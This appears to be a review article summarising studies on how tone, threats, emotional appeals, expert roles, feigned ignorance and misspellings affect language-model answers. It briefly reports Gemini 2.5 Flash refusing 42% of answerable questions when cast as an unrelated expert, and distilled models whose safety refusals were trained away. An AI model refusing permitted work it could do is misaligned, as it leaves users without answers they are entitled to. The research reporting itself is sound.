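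A 4-point difference on a 50-question test is two questions. Dobariya and Kumar reported that eight of the ten comparisons between tones were statistically significant, but their test compared ten runs on the same questions, and scores for each tone barely varied between runs (every very polite run scored between 80% and 82%). The test therefore shows that the difference recurs on these 50 questions, but not that rudeness would help on others.

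In February 2026 the same researchers ran the 50-question test again, as Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, report. The steady rise had gone:

| Tone | GPT-4o, 2025 study | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The gap between the extremes shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4. Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in 2025 but significantly better in 2026. One of these results may be a fluke, or GPT-4o may have changed in between. Either way, the 2025 result doesn't justify advising people to be rude.

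Other studies don't agree on whether rudeness helps or hurts either. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very friendly, neutral and very rude prompts on three other models. According to Dobariya and Kumar, the rude prompts generally did worst, significantly hurting the GPT and Llama models in some humanities subjects but having little effect on Gemini.

### Threats, tips and emotional appeals

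In the early years of ChatGPT, users shared advice to promise models money or threaten them, based mostly on informal trials. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has also said that models tend to do better when threatened. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested such claims on 198 hard questions in graduate-level science and 100 in engineering. They gave five models a plain prompt and eight altered ones, with 25 attempts per question. The additions included offers of a thousand-dollar or trillion-dollar tip, threats to kick a puppy, punch the model or report it to HR, and the line "This is very important to my career!"

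Testing eight additions on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt for each set of questions. Chance alone would make about two in each set significant. Five were significant on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions, nearly all of them for the two Gemini models. So the additions had some effect, but most of the differences were small.

Performance fell most with a mock email that threatened to shut the model down if it ever failed. The Gemini models often replied to the email instead of answering the question. This shows that putting a question inside a story can hurt performance, but it is weak evidence about the effect of threats themselves.

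The largest gain, close to 10 points, was for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions. The prompt described the model as an expert who desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, whose predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and who would earn a billion dollars for doing the task fully. This combines an assigned role, an emotional appeal, a threat, a reward and a hint to check the work, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. Meincke and colleagues treat the gain as a quirk of that model.

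They also report that scores on single questions changed by as much as 36 points in one direction and 35 in the other. These swings are weaker evidence than the 61-point gap in their politeness study, because chance affects a score from 25 attempts more than one from 100. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts with the same prompt will differ by 28 points or more over 5% of the time, and this study made thousands of such comparisons.

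The Penn State researchers' 2026 study added threatening and flattering tones and used 570 questions, ten from each subject of MMLU. For a follow-up, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) drew 570 questions in the same way, wrote new phrases of similar length and told the models to reason step by step. The table shows how many points a threat added to or took from the neutral score in each study.

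| Model | Earlier study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

The direction of the effect of tone reversed for three of the four models. After the earlier study, Dobariya and Kumar had suggested that threats might make GPT-5-nano check for misuse instead of solving the problem, and might make Gemini 2.5 Flash think harder. They called this speculative, and the follow-up supports neither part. The cause of the reversal is uncertain because several things changed at once between the studies. Written reasoning may have made the weaker models less sensitive to tone. Flash Lite's scores rose from between 60% and 73% to between 85% and 88%, and the differences between tones shrank.

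In the follow-up, tone had a larger effect on the length of the answers. Depending on the model, the tone with the shortest answers used 13% to 44% fewer tokens than the tone with the longest. Companies charge by the token, so this affects what users pay. But the phrases also differed in their instructions about how to answer. The rude one included an instruction not to "give any extra text", while the polite one included a request to evaluate the question "carefully". A polite request for brevity might shorten the answers just as much.

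Expressing an emotion in a prompt seems to have little effect on benchmark scores. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on questions from six benchmarks, each preceded by a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. Most scores stayed close to those for the same questions without the added sentence. Strengthening the emotion, from "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid", made little further difference. Sentences written by people led to the same conclusion as sentences written by GPT-4o, though that check covered only 219 medical questions and one model.

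Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, using data on which emotions had led to right answers on similar questions. On new questions, its choices produced more reliable gains than the fixed emotions did on average. So some of the variation between questions follows a pattern that software can learn, although a person writing a prompt has no practical way to know which emotion suits which question.

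### Why a phrase can settle a conflict and leave accuracy unchanged

The large effects that Geng and colleagues found are compatible with the small effects on accuracy because the two kinds of test pose different problems. When two directives conflict, the model can follow either one, and "this is the priority" indicates which to choose. With a hard chemistry question, there is no competing request, and the model already attempts an answer. If it fails, the cause is usually a missing fact or a mistake in reasoning, and adding "this is urgent" provides no information about chemistry.

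The conflict test is also designed to detect small effects. With no added phrase, the models favoured neither directive strongly, so a slight preference could change the outcome. On a factual question, the model may already assign a high probability to one answer, and a small effect won't change which answer it gives. Its answer should change more easily on questions where it is nearly undecided. That would fit the large swings on individual graduate-level questions, which go in both directions and mostly cancel out.

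If this explanation is right, a social phrase should affect accuracy when it is relevant to the answer. The experiments of Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Scores on mathematics and medicine stayed especially close to those with a plain prompt, while scores on questions about social situations, where a feeling is more likely to be relevant, varied more.

Authority has a much stronger effect when someone attaches it to a particular answer. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes tests with notes that supported a wrong answer and differed only in how they worded their source. In every open model, a hedged note changed the fewest answers and a note from a "verified source" changed the most. Laddha and colleagues report from the same work that, in seven of the eight models, the verified-source note changed 45% to 88% of correct answers to wrong ones. Unlike "As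 your supervisor, I need this answered", the note "A verified source says the answer is B" gives information about the answer, so a model that relies on it will be wrong whenever the source is.

The accuracy tests also leave out prompts whose instructions compete for space in the answer, which are common in practice. The test prompts contain one question and perhaps a formatting rule, whereas a real prompt may contain a dozen instructions. A phrase that raises the priority of one instruction could improve the answer without making the model more knowledgeable.

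### "Must" and judgements of obligation

Single words can carry social force too. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) examined whether models can tell when "must", "ought to", "should" and "have to" express a duty. For example, "You should have an umbrella when it rains" is sensible advice, but nobody has a moral or legal duty to carry one.

They took 445 everyday sentences that express no obligation and 445 that do, and asked models whether each was "deontic", a term from philosophy and linguistics for language about duty. Each sentence appeared with and without an obligation word. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the everyday sentences without such a word and 98% with one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share rose from 1% to 86%. Averaged over the models, "must" had the strongest effect at 86% and "have to" the weakest at 64%. "Must not" had about the same effect as "must".

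People also respond to these words, though less strongly. The table gives average ratings from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation).

| Sentences | People, without the word | People, with the word | GPT-4o, without the word | GPT-4o, with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 4.90 |
| Real obligations | 3.11 | 4.17 | 0.30 | 4.95 |

GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake. When a sentence described a real obligation without using one of the words, people rated it 3.11 and GPT-4o rated it 0.30. In both cases, GPT-4o's ratings depended on the word rather than the situation described.

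The result depends partly on what "deontic" means, since a linguist could fairly call "you must take an umbrella" deontic because of its grammar, whether or not there is a real duty. To check this, Park and colleagues also asked whether each sentence was an obligation, and got similar results. But when they asked whether it "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and one other model answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without "must". Other models still answered yes more often with "must". For the GPT models, then, the word seems to have affected how they labelled a sentence more than how they interpreted what it required.

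In another test, Park and colleagues used 110 short scenarios in which someone has an obligation but something then prevents them from meeting it, and asked whether the person still had to comply. Adding "must" to the description of the obligation also made little difference here, and the small changes followed no consistent direction.

The labelling error is also fairly easy to reduce. With an obligation word present, the models on average labelled 88% of the everyday sentences as obligations. Two positive and two negative worked examples cut that to 41%, and adding an instruction to reason lowered it to 28%. The models still recognised 95% of the real obligations.

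In all these tests, "must" was part of the text that the model had to judge. The experiments didn't measure whether a model obeys an instruction more reliably when the instruction itself contains "must".

### Adjectives that help in one place and hurt in another

People also ask for an "accurate", "clear" or "academic" answer and expect the word to help wherever they put it. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) tested this with 100 randomly chosen common adjectives on five models: o3, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-R1. The prompts contained different combinations of the adjectives, followed by one of 285 MMLU questions.

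To find how much one word contributes to a combination, Malmqvist used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. It compares the result with and without the word for every possible combination of the other words, then takes a weighted average of the differences:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φ(i) is the value of word i, M is the number of words, S is a combination that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and v is the score, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weights are the same as those from adding the words to the prompt one at a time in a random order.

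Suppose there are only two adjectives, and a model gets 70% of questions right with neither, 74% with "academic", 70% with "plain" and 68% with both. "Academic" adds 4 points on its own but subtracts 2 when "plain" is already there. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, +1 point, which doesn't show that the effect reversed.

One hundred adjectives have 2^100 possible combinations, far too many to run, so Malmqvist sampled 200 combinations for each question and estimated the values from those. He then placed each model's five most influential adjectives before the question, after it, or in a request to answer as an extremely academic, plain or sarcastic expert. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

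| Model | Adjective | Before the question | After the question | As an expert's trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | academic | −0.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | sarcastic | −7.2 | −25.5 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | complex | −2.4 | −9.9 | +2.1 |
| Phi-3 | long | −3.7 | −13.8 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | advanced | −0.5 | −3.9 | +4.9 |

Placing the word after the question tended to make its effect larger, as with "sarcastic". Turning the word into an expert's trait usually made the effect smaller, and in 9 of the 25 cases it turned a loss into a gain or vice versa. Some reversals are too small to matter in practice. The change for "academic" in GPT-4o mini is 1.5 points at most, about what neutral rewording can produce.

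In GPT-4o mini, one adjective could also strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of another, while Phi-3 responded to each word more independently. Some single words had opposite effects in the two OpenAI models. "Academic" was among the most helpful adjectives for o3 and the most harmful for GPT-4o mini, and the reverse was true of "plain" and "active". But the effects in o3 were tiny, about a tenth of a point for "plain" and "active".

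Malmqvist concludes that a few powerful words account for most of the effect in every model, but his figures support this better for some models than for others. The top ten adjectives accounted for 29% of the total effect on MMLU in Llama 3 70B and 13% in Phi-3. If all 100 words had equal effects, any ten would account for 10%. He found statistically significant effects for every model's top ten adjectives, but he chose those adjectives for their large effects in the same data, which makes significance much easier to reach.

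He also repeated the test for Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B on 50 school science questions. The ranking of the adjectives was almost uncorrelated with their ranking on MMLU (0.002 and 0.019), and each model's top ten for the two tests shared only one adjective. Malmqvist concludes from this that the useful words depend on the task. Noisy estimates would produce the same lack of agreement, and most of these estimates are noisy because the test used only 200 combinations to separate the effects of 100 words. Under either explanation, a list of helpful adjectives from one test doesn't predict which adjectives will help on another.

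## Controlled experiments with assigned roles: asking a model to pretend to be an expert

The argument for telling a model that it is a world-class physicist is based on how models learn. Their training text includes answers to physics questions by professors, students and people guessing on forums, and the professors are right more often. Words that usually come before a professor's answer should therefore make a right answer more likely, even though they give the model no new information about physics. Several AI companies recommend roles in their guides. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) describe a similar rationale, that roles are statistically associated with approaches that tend to produce correct answers.

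There is also reason to expect little benefit from an expert role, as with urgency and threats. A plain prompt may already produce the best answer a model can give, and no role can supply a fact the model never learned. By the same logic, imitating someone who knows less should be easy, since the model only has to avoid using some of what it learned.

Early research gave conflicting results. In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, and some had no plain prompt for comparison. In 2024, Zheng, Pei and colleagues tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit.

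### The Wharton test

Basil and colleagues belong to the same Wharton School group that compared "Please" with "I order you". They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of questions. The first was GPQA Diamond, 198 science questions on which people with a PhD in the relevant field score 65%. The second was 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. Each model answered each question 25 times per prompt.

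Besides a plain prompt, they used 11 roles. Eight were world-class experts in fields from physics to history. The other three were a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a 4-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model's score, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained modestly from five expert roles, including 8.9 points from the engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no significant gains.

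The low-knowledge roles often reduced accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, all three lowered o4-mini's score, and the toddler role lowered GPT-4o's. According to the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, the toddler role reduced accuracy in four of the six models. However, the young-child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on GPQA Diamond by 9.8 points, which Basil and colleagues treat as a quirk of that model.

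When the prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert in an unrelated field, it often refused to answer, saying that it lacked the expertise. On average, it refused in 10.56 of 25 attempts per question, or 42%. A refusal earns no mark, even if the model could have answered correctly. Arguably the model was following the prompt, since a real historian might also decline a question about organic chemistry.

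Even the plain prompt in this test came with a standard system prompt that called the model "a very intelligent assistant". The test therefore measures the effect of adding a specific expert role to general praise, which may be smaller than the effect of adding one to a bare question.

### How many of the differences could be luck

Eleven roles, six models and two tests make at most 11 × 6 × 2 = 132 comparisons with the plain prompt. If no role had any effect, 5% of these comparisons, or 6.6, would still pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance, about half as gains and half as losses. The number of comparisons is probably lower, because the MMLU-Pro results mention only five expert roles. If that test used eight roles in total, the experiment would have 114 comparisons and 5.7 false positives.

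Basil and colleagues report up to six significant gains, five of them for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro. Chance alone would produce about three, but those five gains all share one baseline. If the plain prompt happened to work badly for that model, every expert role would look helpful. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05 / 132, or about 0.0004. Neither the engineering expert's gain (p = 0.002) nor the young child's (p = 0.005) meets that threshold.

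The losses are less likely to be due to chance, which would produce about three. There were at least 13: four on GPQA Diamond and nine on MMLU-Pro. Some of these also share a baseline, such as the three for o4-mini, so the 13 results are not all independent.

### Roles written for a single question

Luz de Araujo and colleagues had slightly more success with expert roles. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some roles, such as "an expert in biology", stayed the same for a whole task. A model wrote the others to fit each question at three levels of specialisation, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation.

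Expert roles significantly lowered accuracy on 0% to 22% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B had no significant losses with the roles written for each question, and the middle level of specialisation raised its accuracy on 37% of the tasks. Gemma 2 27B did worse with the most specialised roles, losing accuracy on 22% of the tasks and gaining on 11%. Chance alone would produce only one or two significant results in 27 tasks, so at least some of the effects in each direction are probably real.

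The gains are also small. Each extra level of specialisation raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, each extra level of education by 0.7, and each step closer to the question's subject by 0.2. A neutral rewording of the prompt can make as much difference. On average, only roles written for a single question gave a significant gain, and these roles contain a hint. For example, "an expert in the properties of the ceiling function" identifies the piece of mathematics the question is about. No prompt gave the hint without the role, so the study can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the hint.

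Irrelevant details had larger effects. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models one of 12 names or one of six favourite colours, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 points. This measure exaggerates the typical effect because it uses the worst name or colour for each task, but a separate analysis of the average effect also found a significant loss. Telling the model that irrelevant details should not affect its answers helped only the largest models (70 billion parameters or more).

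### Why a role might change style more than knowledge

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. A model gets most of its facts from the first round of training, and its tone, format and refusals from instruction training. A role is an instruction, so it strengthens the behavior learned in instruction training but adds no knowledge. It may even interfere with recall by shifting the model toward following instructions.

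One study tested six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 12 roles at three lengths. The shortest was a label such as "You are a mathematician", and the longest was a description of about 150 tokens. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with the short label and 66.3% with the long description.

The test of style was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part open questions on which another model scores each answer from 1 to 10. Long role descriptions raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, and also helped with writing and role-play. Scores fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. In one example, the model was asked how likely two dice are to total at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 with no role, but miscounted the outcomes when given the role of a mathematician.

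Assigning a model the role of "safety monitor" made it refuse more harmful requests. On one benchmark of 79 such requests, the refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals. The short label alone produced about half the gain. The safety benchmarks contained only harmful or potentially unsafe requests, so they don't measure how often the role would make a model refuse harmless ones.

In a further comparison, Hu and colleagues assigned the model the role that best matched each question's category. The last two models in the table are reasoning-distilled, meaning developers trained them on reasoning generated by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

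| Model | MMLU, no role | MMLU, matched role | MT-Bench, no role | MT-Bench, matched role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

Accuracy on MMLU fell in every model, but style improved much less consistently. Mistral's scores fell in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and role-play.

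The size of the MMLU losses is also questionable. Llama's accuracy on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Forgetting facts can't explain a score that low, so the role must have disturbed how the model chose a letter. (The role for that subject was a "helpful assistant", not an expert.) Hu and colleagues took the letter with the highest probability as the answer. Hua and colleagues found that this method exaggerates sensitivity to wording. The models in the Wharton test showed no such collapse.

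The reasoning-distilled models responded differently on MT-Bench. Every role, whatever its subject, raised their scores in reasoning, coding and science, the areas that dominated their extra training. A matching expert did little or no better than a random role. Hu and colleagues conclude that the added text triggered the models' trained habit of reasoning at length, so the expertise in the role hardly mattered. The models also refused almost no harmful requests, with or without a role, because the extra training had removed their earlier safety training. This is good evidence that a role can strengthen only what a model has already learned.

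The evidence that roles improve style depends on the model that scored the answers. Hu and colleagues found a bias towards long answers while building a system to decide when roles help. When Mistral scored its own answers one at a time, it gave higher scores to those written as a mathematician in 68 of 100 cases. A separate judge scored Mistral's mathematics answers 2.95 points lower with that role. Their system therefore compares two answers side by side, in both orders. But the MT-Bench scores come from a judge that rates one answer at a time, so some of the gains may be due to longer answers. Each category has only ten questions, and the uncertainty in a category's score is often about half a point, nearly as large as the biggest gains.

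### Open-ended work: more depth, less clarity and less obedience

People who assign a role often want advice, an explanation or a document, and rarely a multiple-choice answer. Two studies from 2026 tested roles on tasks like these, where style is part of the quality.

For *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues wrote 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each one with no role, with a general expert role, and with a more detailed role from a collection of 38. Software compared the text of the detailed roles with the question, and either the software picked the closest match or another model made the final choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced them.

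| Prompt | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of all six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Role picked by text similarity | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 4.35 |
| Role picked by similarity, then by a model | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost equal because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly cancel out. Which prompt is better depends on what the reader needs. For requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, the best role scored slightly higher than the prompt without a role (4.40 against 4.38). For requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, the prompt without a role scored higher (4.44 against 4.32 for the same role). The detailed roles also produced longer answers with more caveats and specialist terms. Xiao and colleagues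 didn't adjust for length, and they acknowledge that the judge may favour long or professional-sounding text.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, did adjust for it. They took real conversations in which a user had assigned a role and asked for a piece of work, such as a clinical guideline from a cardiologist. They wrote each request in two versions that differed only in the role. To both versions they added the same one to three rules that software can check, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly eight sentences. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns.

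The table shows results for six of the eight models. The first two columns give the change caused by the role, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last two give the percentage of prompts for which the model obeyed every rule.

| Model | Expert depth | Complete procedure | Rules obeyed, no role | Rules obeyed, with role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | +0.99 | +0.69 | 76.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +0.96 | +0.80 | 84.5% | 55.6% |
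| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | 78.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | 74.9% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | 89.4% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | 89.0% | 58.9% |

In one case, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries changed a generic answer into a specific one. The new answer included a warning that the fluids doctors normally give for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

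Much of the gain in depth came from longer answers. Adjusting for length reduced the gain for the Qwen models from 0.97 to 0.36, which was still significant. Three people who scored 100 pairs largely agreed with the judge on depth. Other judges agreed less on the size of the gain. When four models scored the same 200 pairs, three found gains in depth of 0.28 to 0.37, while Claude Opus 4.8 found only 0.05.

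The longer answers also contained slightly more unsupported details, such as statistics and the names of institutions. This difference disappeared after the adjustment for length, so the role seems to add such details by making the model write more.

The drop in instruction-following doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, and length doesn't explain it. Compliance fell most for rules that apply throughout a text, such as forbidden words or a sentence count, and less for titles and section labels. Ji and colleagues suggest that providing the expert detail the role requires competes with following the user's rules. Oddly, though, models with quite different scores under the plain prompt all scored between 52% and 60% with a role, so something in the role prompts may have caused the same failures in every model.

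Hu and colleagues list format among the things that roles improve, but their judge rated how well organised an answer was, while Ji and colleagues checked whether it followed the user's explicit rules. An answer can look more professional and still ignore the request for eight sentences, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

### Pretending to know less

If a role can suppress a model's knowledge but not add to it, a weak role should lower accuracy much more than a strong one raises it. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, tested both kinds of role on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, repeated three times. The strong role was a pupil who excels at mathematics and makes no mistakes. The weak role was a pupil who struggles with arithmetic and word problems, with an instruction to make realistic mistakes. In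 a further version, the model reviewed its answer and revised it to fit the role better.

| Model | No role | Strong pupil | Weak pupil | Weak pupil, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

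Across all the models and versions of the prompt, the strong role changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +5.6 points, while the weak role lowered it by 0 to 72 points. This is limited evidence for the expected asymmetry, because a model that already scores 99% has almost no room to improve. Only Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo had much room, about 25 points, and they gained between 2 and 6. The Wharton results are better evidence that a role can't supply missing knowledge, because the questions were much harder.

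The table also shows that models don't always withhold what they know when asked. In the weak role, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, wrote hesitant, confused-sounding reasoning but still gave the right answer. The large drops came from long, explicit instructions to make mistakes. In preliminary tests, a single sentence describing a below-average pupil produced the same output as one describing an above-average pupil.

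Newer models have the same difficulty with a vague role. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave six models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken, and told the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who "may not always answer correctly". The pupils got 69% right, while the models got 96% to 98%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the newest of the six, scored highest. The gap remained when the instructions were in Norwegian. A role like this leaves the model to work out which questions a child would get wrong, and how often.

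Companies use models to simulate people answering surveys, so Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told models to play a person who had never heard of a particular obscure product, ingredient or organisation. When asked whether they knew it, two models each denied it on all 96 questions. But their ratings in a separate test suggest that the knowledge still had an effect.

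To detect this, Lee and colleagues paired each real item with a similar-looking invented one, such as "psyllium husk" with "Psyllyer humb". Someone who knows neither should rate them about the same. Across five models and 88 items with favourable facts about them, the real item scored 0.32 points higher on a 7-point scale. For household chemicals with known hazards, the real item scored 0.57 points lower than the invented one. The second result suggests that what the models knew about the items affected the ratings, since familiarity alone should not lower them. The invented names may still differ from the real ones in how natural they look, and the study didn't include people for comparison.

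A role can also specify which facts a character cannot know. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested such roles with 480 scenes from games and simulations. In one, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. The prompt includes the Spanish sentence and a list of the character's languages, and another character asks what the mechanics said. Each scene has a second version with a different object and place. To cancel out lucky guesses, Zhang took the share of replies that mentioned the scene's own facts and subtracted the share that mentioned the other version's facts.

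By this measure, 11 open models used what was said in 67% of replies when their character could not understand the speech, and in 72% when it could not hear it. Most of these models answered correctly when asked directly what the character could perceive. Five of six commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 made this mistake in at most 1% of replies, and still used the information nearly every time the character was allowed to know it. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, made the mistake in 26% of replies when the speech was in a language its character did not know, but more reasoning before the reply lowered this to 3%.

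Strong models can withhold a specific fact when the prompt makes the boundary clear, but not all do so reliably. Gemma 4 31B went from 0% to 62% when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information. Combined format changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0% to 21%, while four other commercial models stayed at or below 1%.

Leaving information out of the prompt is more reliable than telling a model to ignore it. Zhang stopped the leaks by giving the models only what the character could observe. Balog and Bakken used a similar method to get closer to the pupils' results. They had the model extract a limited number of statements from the text, to imitate a child's limited working memory, then answer from those statements alone.

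## Misspelled prompts: what models recover and what word filters miss

Misspellings in prompts are usually accidental, and models still understand most misspelled text, even though the tokeniser turns it into a different sequence of tokens. A filter that only looks for listed words can't interpret misspellings, so it can block a message that a model would understand as harmless.

### Putting a word back together

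*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and the typo "youneg", which becomes two, such as "you" and "neg". The model has to cope with unfamiliar pieces as well as a wrong letter.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) studies the unfamiliar pieces alone by changing how a prompt is split into tokens while leaving its text unchanged. For example, "probable" can be a single token or the two tokens "prob" and "able". The open model OLMo-2 7B usually still understood the task, although training normally includes only the standard split and none of this model's training was aimed at handling others. As training went on, the average gap between the model's internal values for standard and resplit prompts shrank in every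 layer plotted except the last. The same happened for prompts with typos.

OLMo-2 still failed more programming tasks when prompts were split in unusual ways than when they were split the standard way, although it solved a few tasks only with an unusual split.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed models questions one letter at a time and looked for the original words inside the model. At each letter, they compared the model's internal values with the embedding of every token in its vocabulary and listed the five closest tokens. A token from the normal version of the question counted as recovered if it appeared on any of these lists. If a question normally has five different tokens and four of them are recovered, the recovery score is 80%. The table gives the range of scores over four sets of multiple-choice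 questions, using the layer with the highest recovery.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5 to 7.8 | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.3 to 9.1 | 51% to 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 to 35.8 | 56% to 71% |

Yang and colleagues tested whether the models use these rebuilt words by subtracting the part of the internal values that represented each one. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this from an early layer onwards, but changed little when they started in a late layer, presumably because the model had already used the words to work out what the question meant. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the early layers also reduced word recovery and accuracy.

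The recovery score doesn't predict accuracy by itself, since Llama recovered more than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. Timing may be part of the reason, because Llama's early layers recovered only about a quarter of the tokens and most of the others appeared too late to help. Within a family, models that recovered more tokens early tended to lose less accuracy, but Yang and colleagues could not explain the differences between families.

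### Letters or context?

Scrambled words are harder than the words in these experiments, which had every letter correct and in order. A popular internet meme, wrongly attributed to a Cambridge University study, is that people can read a word with its middle letters in any order as long as the first and last stay in place. But some words, such as "form" and "from", then become impossible to tell apart.

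*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reports that 1,372 of the about 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, become identical to another word when the order of the middle letters is ignored. They make up only 0.12% of the vocabulary but include very common words such as "from". On average, each appears 1,828 times, for a total of about 2.5 million occurrences in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. So around one word in 40 is ambiguous when scrambled.

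In these cases, only context can show which word was meant. Sperduti and Moreo replaced the ambiguous word with a blank in 2.55 million sentences and had BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly 96.58% of the time, but only 39% of the time for "spectre" and "sceptre". Always choosing the more common word might also score well when one candidate is as common as "from", so the 96.58% doesn't measure the value of context alone. The rest of each sentence was spelled correctly, which is unlikely in a hurriedly typed message. The experiment shows that the surrounding words are usually enough to identify the right one, but it doesn't test whether today's chatbots use them.

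They also trained small BERT models on Wikipedia with the middle letters of every longer word sorted alphabetically. With equal training, the average score on a set of language tests was 0.675, compared with 0.712 for a model trained on normal text. Four times as much training raised the 0.675 to 0.709. When they sorted all the letters, including the first and last, the score stayed at about 0.694 even with extra training. So the first and last letters seem to preserve useful information, as the meme suggests.

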